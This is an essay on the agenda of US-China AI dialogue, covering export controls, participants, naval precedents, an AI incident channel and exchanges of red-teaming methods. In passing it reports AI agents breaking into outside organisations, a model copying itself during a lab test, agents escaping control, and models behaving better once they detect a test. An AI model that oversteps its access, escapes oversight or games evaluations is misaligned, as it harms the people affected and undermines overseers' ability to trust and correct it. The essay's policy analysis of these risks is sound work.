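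Washington's position on export controls is also less firm than it sounds. At Busan in October 2025, it suspended a new export-control rule for a year, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Domino Theory reports that the Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026. China is not known to have promised anything on AI safety as part of either step. So the United States has traded export controls for minerals and relaxed them for business reasons, but it has not used them to bargain over AI risk.

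China's small orders for the H200 suggest that chip relief may also be worth less to Beijing than it was. If its value fell from +3 to +1 in the example, accepting a training limit in exchange would leave China a point worse off, and the bargain would fail. More advanced chips might still tempt Beijing, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

### Keeping the hard issues off the table

In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed avoiding the bargaining problem through a regular exchange among technical experts, in which neither government would make its actions conditional on the other doing the same. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each side would explain how it tests models and limits particular risks, then adopt whatever it found useful.

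They would keep three American and Chinese grievances out of the room:

- **Export controls.** The United States wouldn't offer to relax them, but it also wouldn't use the safety talks to hold back Chinese models.
- **Open-source models.** Experts could discuss how to make them more secure. American officials wouldn't press China to stop releasing them, since Beijing would see this as an attack on its companies' main strategy.
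- **Access to American models.** Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could use such a model to defend their networks, but they think the subject is too toxic in Washington to raise.

Chris McGuire, who wants the talks to produce real limits, would also keep chips off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander consider such limits unrealistic for now and would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until the talks have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

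Of the deals in the table, their approach secures those that both sides would accept anyway and gives up on the training limit. This is sensible for anyone who thinks the limit cannot be achieved, but a poor choice for those who think it is what the world most needs, because they have to find something to offer China in return and this agenda removes the most obvious candidate.

The approach also favors Washington, because existing export controls stay in place if nobody discusses them, and Chinese diplomats can see this. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in a well-known 1962 article on politics that keeping a subject off the agenda is a form of power.

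In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Kimmel makes a similar case from experience as a diplomat. Kimmel argues that officials' choices for the first dialogue will have an outsized effect, so they should start with the areas where progress is easiest, perhaps with a working group on one or two of them. The group would first share information that neither side loses much by disclosing, then move on to closer cooperation. Export controls would stay in the economic channels that already deal with them.

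Kimmel doesn't present this as a case for military AI topics in general, since the experts in the poll also favoured several topics that don't concern armed forces. Kimmel is more sceptical of the most ambitious AGI proposals. China is building up its nuclear forces towards parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel expects it to treat AI the same way and to suspect that a pause in training is a covert attempt to contain China.

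Kimmel also reports the hawks' main objection, that long talks favour whichever side prefers the status quo. Either government might want a dialogue because it looks responsible or fills a gap in a summit document. An easy first topic makes this more likely, since both governments can announce progress without changing anything.

### Who comes to the meeting

The first topic also influences whom each government sends. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, matches possible topics with Chinese agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both governments, the people who understand frontier models lack authority and the people with authority can't evaluate the models. The table draws on both papers.

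| First topic | Likely Chinese participants | Likely American participants | What they would lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing frontier models | Cyberspace Administration of China | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Any say over weapons; CAISI can't regulate companies |
| Long-term direction of AI | Ministry of Science and Technology | White House science office | A direct role in regulating models |
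| Strategic stability and arms control | Foreign ministry's arms control department | State Department's arms control bureau | Command of the armed forces |
| Chips and tariffs | Vice premier He Lifeng and the commerce ministry | Treasury and Commerce | Military expertise |

MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither delegation, as Sheehan describes them, included a defence ministry. The Chinese side came from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and a Communist Party commission on foreign affairs. The Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, Sheehan believes, Commerce. No one at the meeting, then, ran the military units that would have had to change their procedures under an agreement on weapons.

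Accounts also differ on how much technical expertise was at the meeting. Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, says the United States brought technical experts and China didn't. The Asia Society says the meeting sorely lacked technical expertise and blames both governments for using generalists. It may be judging the offices that ran the talks, while the others are judging the individuals who travelled.

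Talks between military officers would produce a different kind of agreement from talks between engineers. A naval captain can say how close a drone may come to a destroyer and then give the order. An engineer from a testing institute can show how a model behaved when someone tried to make it help with a cyberattack, but can't promise that a company will delay the model's release. Sheehan adds that on the Chinese side, the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while the powerful have little experience of such talks.

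Some topics would bring unexpected participants into the talks. Since April 2024, the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear warheads has worked with the national laboratories to test whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The Asia Society thinks it would be hard to leave those experts out of talks on such misuse. Talks on a topic that sounds civilian could therefore include nuclear weapons specialists, even though talks on one that sounds military might involve only diplomats.

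The choice of participants can also bring the issue of chips back into the talks. In 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main research institutes, on a trade blacklist. American officials who want its engineers at a meeting on model testing would have to explain why Washington restricts what they may buy.

### Which ministry runs the dialogue

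At least two Chinese ministries now speak for the AI dialogue. The commerce ministry said in September that it would stay in close contact with the Americans about follow-up work through the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as part of a relationship of "strategic stability", Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

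Each ministry would tend to steer the talks towards subjects it knows. Trade officials look for mutual concessions, so if they led, AI would be more likely to become part of a package with tariffs and chips. The foreign ministry's arms control department would be more comfortable with declarations and rules of conduct. Sheehan considers the arms control department a better choice than the North America department, which led in Geneva, because the arms control department already coordinates AI policy for the ministry.

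The Asia Society describes the Chinese military as a parallel channel, with its own teams that follow commercial AI and report upwards. A military-first agenda would therefore need the military as a third Chinese participant, and its officers would probably want Xi's explicit approval before describing any of their work.

Putting trade officials in charge of the AI talks also ties the talks to the trade calendar. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi would probably have to settle planned tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce when they meet in Miami in December. If they fall out over tariffs, the officials responsible for AI may stop meeting for reasons unrelated to AI. The arrangement could also help the AI talks, because a government that wants a tariff deal has a reason to keep its other discussions friendly.

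### What counts as success, and what becomes a precedent

Some former American officials would consider the dialogue a success just for taking place. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that without talks the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

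That test is weak because almost any meeting passes it. Because she set it in public, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. MacCarthy and Schonander set a somewhat higher standard, a shared understanding of a short list of risks and of technical ways to reduce them. An advocate of a training limit would call either result a failure if the biggest training runs carried on as before. People who disagree about the agenda will therefore disagree about whether the talks worked, even when they read the same communiqué.

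The wording of early agreements tends to last. The Lima phrase about human control was narrow, but American and Chinese officials have since used the idea in much broader promises. An opening agreement on military AI could likewise settle what "human control" means before anyone has discussed an agent that escapes from a laboratory. If the term meant only that an officer approves a strike, it would offer little guidance on software that acts without orders.

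The Trump administration worries most about a precedent for regulation. Kratsios rejected a drift towards global governance and said that the United States opposes any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 countries not to govern AI. American officials might therefore refuse a harmless technical standard because it could lead to regulation. A rule for drones at sea would alarm them less, since it would be hard to extend to OpenAI.

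### Do small agreements grow?

The best-known example of starting small and succeeding is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft harassed each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The Americans proposed talks in 1968, the Soviets accepted in 1970, and the two governments signed the agreement in May 1972.

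The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and set out signals for announcing manoeuvres. It did not limit weapons or cover submerged submarines. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, and the two navies signed without setting any. Officers from both sides then met almost every year to review incidents, usually without publicity.

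Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The meetings survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which ended many other contacts.

The case is much weaker evidence that small agreements lead to larger ones. The two countries signed their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons the day after the naval agreement, but they had been negotiating those limits since 1969, so the naval talks can't have built the trust behind them. The closest thing to a follow-up was a 1973 protocol that protected merchant ships from mock attacks. The two countries didn't sign a broader agreement on dangerous military activities, which covered land and air forces too, until 1989, when relations had improved for other reasons.

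A small agreement can reduce the demand for a larger one. The 1963 test ban stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, but the two superpowers then carried out more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty. Negotiators didn't finish a complete ban until 1996, and it still isn't in force. If a statement about human control over weapons calmed public fear of AI in the same way, leaders might feel less pressure to deal with superintelligence.

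The 2015 US-China agreement on cyber theft is a clearer case of an early agreement that did not lead to a larger one. During Xi's visit to Washington that year, the two governments promised not to conduct or support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Chinese break-ins at American firms fell around that time, though the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun about a year earlier. Ministers held several meetings on cybercrime, but by 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was accusing China of breaking the promise. Kimmel says that neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

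The naval agreement and the cyber promise differed mostly in what each side could see. A collision leaves visible damage, and both captains know where their ships were. A victim of cyber theft may find out what was taken, but not why. Rules for how drones and ships behave near each other would resemble the naval agreement, while a promise to involve a person in every major operation depends on something the other side can't observe.

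Copying the naval model isn't enough, however. The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, but it provided for meetings without setting rules of conduct. The Hainan collision followed three years later, and the two militaries agreed on rules for encounters only in 2014. The Soviet navy sailed the world's oceans and wanted the same freedom as the American one, whereas China's main complaint is that American forces operate near its coast at all. American officials have said China sees safety rules there as giving seat belts to speeding drivers. A Chinese official could feel the same about helping American companies race more safely.

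### Where the theory and the record part

Theory predicts that an all-or-nothing demand over chips could prevent both governments from reaching even their easiest agreement. This hasn't happened. Beijing keeps complaining about chips but has accepted the easy measures.

One reason may be that the table gives each government a single set of scores, as if it were one player. In practice, a Chinese diplomat can press the complaint about chips while Xi separately decides to accept a sentence on nuclear weapons. The scores also change with relations between the two countries. China halted the nuclear talks in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan, an issue outside any AI agenda.

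There is much less evidence on whether the two sides would sign a package if neither would sign its parts separately. Washington has never publicly offered chips in exchange for a limit on training, and Beijing has never publicly said what it would want in return for accepting one.

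## Measures that serve both agendas

The same frontier model might help a criminal hack a hospital's computers, help a general hack an air defence network, and escape from the laboratory testing it. Diplomats who discuss that model are addressing both military AI and the risks of more capable AI, so the choice between the two agendas is partly false. But some measures serve only one agenda, such as a rule on how close a drone may fly to a destroyer, which does nothing about superintelligence, or a limit on training runs, which won't stop a watch officer from accepting a false alarm. The agendas overlap most in cyber operations, where Claude Mythos is the best-known case.

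### Claude Mythos and the return to talks

Mythos became known for finding software flaws. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, it may also be able to turn them quickly into exploit chains, the series of steps that take an attacker from a first weakness to control of a system. The same skill can help a bank repair its own software or an armed force attack someone else's. AI companies use much the same programming skill to speed up their research, so Mythos also matters to people worried about AGI.

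American officials also saw Mythos in more than one way. Bessent called it a revolutionary step that would keep the United States ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. Geopolitechs cites a Wall Street Journal report from early May that the talks could cover models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools, a list that includes items from both agendas.

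Mythos probably explains why AI returned to the agenda that spring, but not why the summit took place, since Trump had announced his trip to China months before. It's also unclear what persuaded Beijing. During the summit Bessent credited the American lead (Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By October he had a different explanation, telling Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that the Chinese hadn't realised how powerful their own open-source models were. He mentioned an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Both explanations are an American negotiator's account of Chinese motives, so neither is strong evidence.

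Some Chinese observers suspect that Washington asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large, according to Geopolitechs. The incident channel and an exchange of testing methods are easier to defend against that suspicion because they limit neither country's models.

### What would trigger a warning

The governments have said the channel is for serious AI incidents, but they haven't defined "serious." Wang Zhiyuan (2026), a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, says the main disagreement is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone.

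After the Beijing summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the think tank IAPS published provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the most detailed public design for such a channel. They define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system fails, behaves unexpectedly, or is hacked or misused, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include criminals stealing a frontier model and spreading it, and a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job.

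The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations would probably meet this definition. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health database probably wouldn't, because it didn't require a large emergency response. A model that copied itself during a closed laboratory test and harmed nobody wouldn't count either, although people worried about loss of control would want to know about it.

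A lower threshold would soon bring too many messages onto the emergency line. Wang cites a British research centre that recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026. If each case led to a message, the duty officers would get about ten a day and might miss a serious one. The governments could report minor cases monthly and keep the emergency line for the rest.

A near miss from the spring of 2026 shows how hard the choice can be. According to Wang's retelling of the CNN report about the Chinese cargo ship, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot, which produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Americans had no error to report before then, because they believed the chatbot, and afterwards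 they had little reason to tell China. A message would have been most useful if they had boarded the ship, found nothing, and needed to explain themselves before China responded.

### What a warning could say

In a message about an escaped agent, American officials might give the time it left its test network, the addresses of the computers it had reached in China, and the stolen passwords it was using. They would say that nobody had ordered the intrusion, ask the Chinese side to keep its computer logs, and promise another message in two hours. A Chinese officer would acknowledge the message, pass the addresses to engineers who could disconnect the machines, and tell the armed forces that the Americans were calling the intrusion an accident.

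The Chinese armed forces might not believe a US warning that an intrusion was accidental. Suppose officers in Beijing think there is a 50% chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack, and that the United States would send a warning in 80% of real accidents but also in 40% of deliberate attacks, to gain time. After a warning, the chance that the intrusion is an attack falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%. If the United States would send a false warning in only 10% of attacks, the chance falls to about 11%.

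With the same numbers, however, the chance of a deliberate attack rises from 50% to 75% if no warning comes, because the Americans would usually have reported an accident. So once both sides rely on a channel, silence becomes more alarming, even if the only reason is that a company hasn't noticed its model is missing.

Details that the other side can check make a message more believable. If Chinese engineers find the agent at the addresses in the message, they know that at least part of it is true. But they could also learn from those details which flaws the American model can exploit. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and exclude intelligence and arguments about blame.

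### Who would run the channel

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, because governments often suspend military contacts during political disputes. In one version, the State Department would lead on the American side, with technical help from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. China's foreign ministry would lead on the Chinese side, working with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Officials would also use the channel for routine exchanges, to get to know each other and check that the equipment works.

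The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, also stresses regular contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) advise that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall, two of the institute's experts, describe arguing in China that both countries have a common interest in preventing loss of control, and that acting on it is not a concession.

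Jiang proposes a military hotline. As AsiaOne describes it, a government could use the line to explain that its AI had acted by accident or without orders, or that officials were still investigating. Jiang worries about automated cyber defences that set each other off faster than people can intervene. A hotline would be too slow to stop such an exchange, but it might keep commanders from responding to the damage with missiles.

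The designs differ mainly in what they cover and who takes part.

| Design | What it covers | Who runs it | What follows a message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elmgren and Koh | Sudden AI dangers that need an urgent, large-scale response | Civilian agencies | Voluntary technical exchange |
| Godek and Elmgren | AI incidents, as the two governments jointly define them | A standing dialogue with civilian and military subgroups | Consultation and a joint review |
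| Jiang's hotline | Unusual AI operations that could look like attacks | The armed forces | Not specified in public reports |
| The governments' channel | Serious incidents involving either country's models | Not announced | Not announced |

Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by a state outside the civilian channel, but in the first hour of an intrusion nobody may know whether a state is behind it. Diplomats running a purely civilian channel would therefore need a quick way to reach military officers. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about missiles and other weapons with foreign governments, has such a link because a State Department official directs it and a senior military officer is the deputy director.

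A government can't warn the other side about an incident it doesn't know about, however fast the hotline between Washington and Beijing is. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher who questions whether the two sides will use the system effectively, and notes that it doesn't include private companies. OpenAI took about two months to notice its agent's intrusion in Australia and longer to tell the Australian government.

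### Calls that nobody answered

China may not answer at all. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University and Alison McFarland of Princeton argue that Beijing willingly negotiates crisis lines but rarely uses them in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, list these cases:

- **1999:** After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, China's leader Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.
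- **2001:** After the Hainan collision, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador.
- **2016:** The Chinese ship that seized an American underwater drone acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them.
- **2022:** America's defence secretary and its top military officer couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.
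- **2023:** China refused the defence secretary's call after the United States shot down its balloon.

US-China crisis communication had its main success in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election. General Milley used the Defense Telephone Link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Unofficial Track 2 contacts had helped by passing China's worries to the Pentagon.

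Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this record. Chinese strategists often see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, so they may not want to calm it quickly. Beijing also thinks crisis lines make American forces near China bolder. An officer who spoke to the Americans without permission could be accused of being under foreign influence, so nobody answers until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days.

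Some of these reasons apply less to an escaped AI model. Chinese leaders gain no leverage by leaving such a model on their own networks, and a warning about it gives American ships no extra freedom near China. The 2020 case suggests that China will take a call that might reveal whether an attack is coming. Chinese officials should therefore find it easier to receive a warning than to send one, because sending one would mean admitting a Chinese failure to a rival, probably after asking several superiors.

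A text-only hotline could help a little. Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, has proposed one, according to Freeman and McFarland. A junior officer could confirm that a message had arrived without discussing it, and senior officials would have time to write an answer. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also used text. By contrast, Elmgren and Koh say that the Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

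If China reads the messages but never sends any, American officials may ask why they are the only ones admitting mistakes. Wang's account suggests that reciprocity matters to Beijing too. The governments could begin with messages that embarrass neither side, such as a weekly test or a warning about a criminal group attacking both countries.

### Comparing how to test models

The second measure is for the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks before anything goes wrong. In May, Singer recommended that they start with this topic. They could compare how they organise *red teams*, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before release.

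A single test can serve both agendas. For example, testers might put an AI agent in a closed computer network and tell it to find a way out. If the agent succeeds, a company learns that it might escape, a bank learns what criminals may soon be able to do, and a military learns that it could be useful for attacking networks.

If an American company and a Chinese one both report that their model never gave a dangerous answer, each side can learn little from the other's report without knowing how many times the other tried to get one. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every thousand attempts. A team that tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, while a team that tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance. The companies could share their number of attempts while revealing almost nothing sensitive.

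Other details are more dangerous. The correct answers to a biology test might be part of a recipe for a weapon. A list of prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help others get past them too. A test that uses unrepaired software flaws contains tools for a break-in. This was a real difficulty with Mythos, since Geopolitechs reported in May that most of the flaws the model had found still had no fix.

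Singer would therefore keep some things out of the exchange, including the prompts that testers use to make models reveal sensitive data and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Officials could still discuss topics such as which dangers to test for, how many attempts to make, how much computing power to allow, and when to repeat a test after a model has changed. They could also compare how they detect a model that behaves better because it has recognised a test.

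A method for testing models can help an attacker even when no single answer does. Better ways of measuring how well a model hacks would help a company decide whether to release it, but would also help a military unit choose the best model for an attack. The two governments can't remove this risk, but they can reduce it by starting with tests of safeguards, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and leaving out techniques that get the most skill out of a model.

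Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, especially if inspectors could examine a model's code and training data. Exchanging testing methods avoids most of this risk because each country tests its own models. But each side then has to trust the other's results. China can see how the Americans run a test without knowing whether they ran it properly on their newest model.

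McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI policy and company rules in their original languages, and found several areas of moderate or strong overlap in how the two countries see and try to manage risks. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called its results similar to Anthropic's. The need for cooperation may be greater for open models, which anyone can download and change. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

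It isn't obvious who would take part for the United States. According to the Asia Society, no single American institution is in charge of testing models, and the process that Trump's June 2026 executive order began is classified, voluntary and mainly about cyber risks. Singer wants the government to work closely with AI companies, which know their models best. But the companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses, so officials would need enough expertise to notice what they left out.

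### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Scholars were debating a similar divide before the current talks began. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University called it a mistake to split the subject into separate camps for today's harms and distant dangers. Work on making systems reliable and understandable helps with both, and the rules and institutions created for today's AI affect how people will manage later systems.

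In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the camps could work together through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. People make such an agreement when they support the same measure for different reasons without trying to settle which reason is right. A Chinese general might want an incident channel to prevent an accidental war, while an American safety researcher might want it to deal with runaway models. Both can support the channel without agreeing on whether AGI is near.

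The arrangement works until their reasons lead to different answers, as they could with the model that copies itself in a closed test. The researcher would want to send a message at once because the copying is an early sign of danger, while the general might see no reason to tell a rival about a harmless laboratory result. Officials can set up the line before settling this disagreement, but they will have to settle it when they write the threshold for sending a message.

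Yeo and Jeong's proposal assumes that talk of AGI draws attention away from present dangers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's potential for catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout.

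This finding is good evidence that worrying about one kind of danger doesn't have to crowd out worry about another. It's weaker evidence about diplomacy, because the participants read headlines about harms such as bias and false information and didn't have to divide limited time between subjects. Officials at a two-day meeting would have less time for autonomous drones if they spent more on AI systems that escape human control.

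### Whether a shared agenda would weaken both

That shortage of time is the best objection to combining the agendas. If officials try to cover drones, nuclear warnings, escaped AI agents and biological weapons in one dialogue, they may spend only a few minutes on each and agree on little more than a sentence about responsible AI. A longer list also gives each side more chances to complain. Kimmel recalls that earlier talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

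Supporters of shared measures can reply that a narrow measure, such as the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, can serve both camps without a broad agenda. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that co-runs the Track 2 dialogue with Brookings, similarly advises officials not to address all of AI governance at once. It recommends sorting the shared risks into misuse by non-state actors, failures of advanced systems, and effects on society as a whole. Failures of advanced systems could include both a faulty military system and a runaway model.

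An incident channel and better tests would serve both agendas, but they wouldn't achieve what each camp wants most. An incident channel wouldn't stop a navy from sending out drones that attack without a radio link, and better tests wouldn't stop a company from training a superintelligence. Officials could easily spend a year on shared measures because they are the least controversial, and put off both of the harder subjects.

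Some of that year's work would still help later. A limit that takes effect when a model becomes too dangerous needs tests that both governments accept. Otherwise, they would argue about whether a model had reached that point. A rule for drones would need a way to report a malfunction quickly. If the officials drafting the channel's threshold include one exercise in which a drone goes astray and another in which an AI agent escapes, they will find out fairly soon which parts of the two problems are the same.
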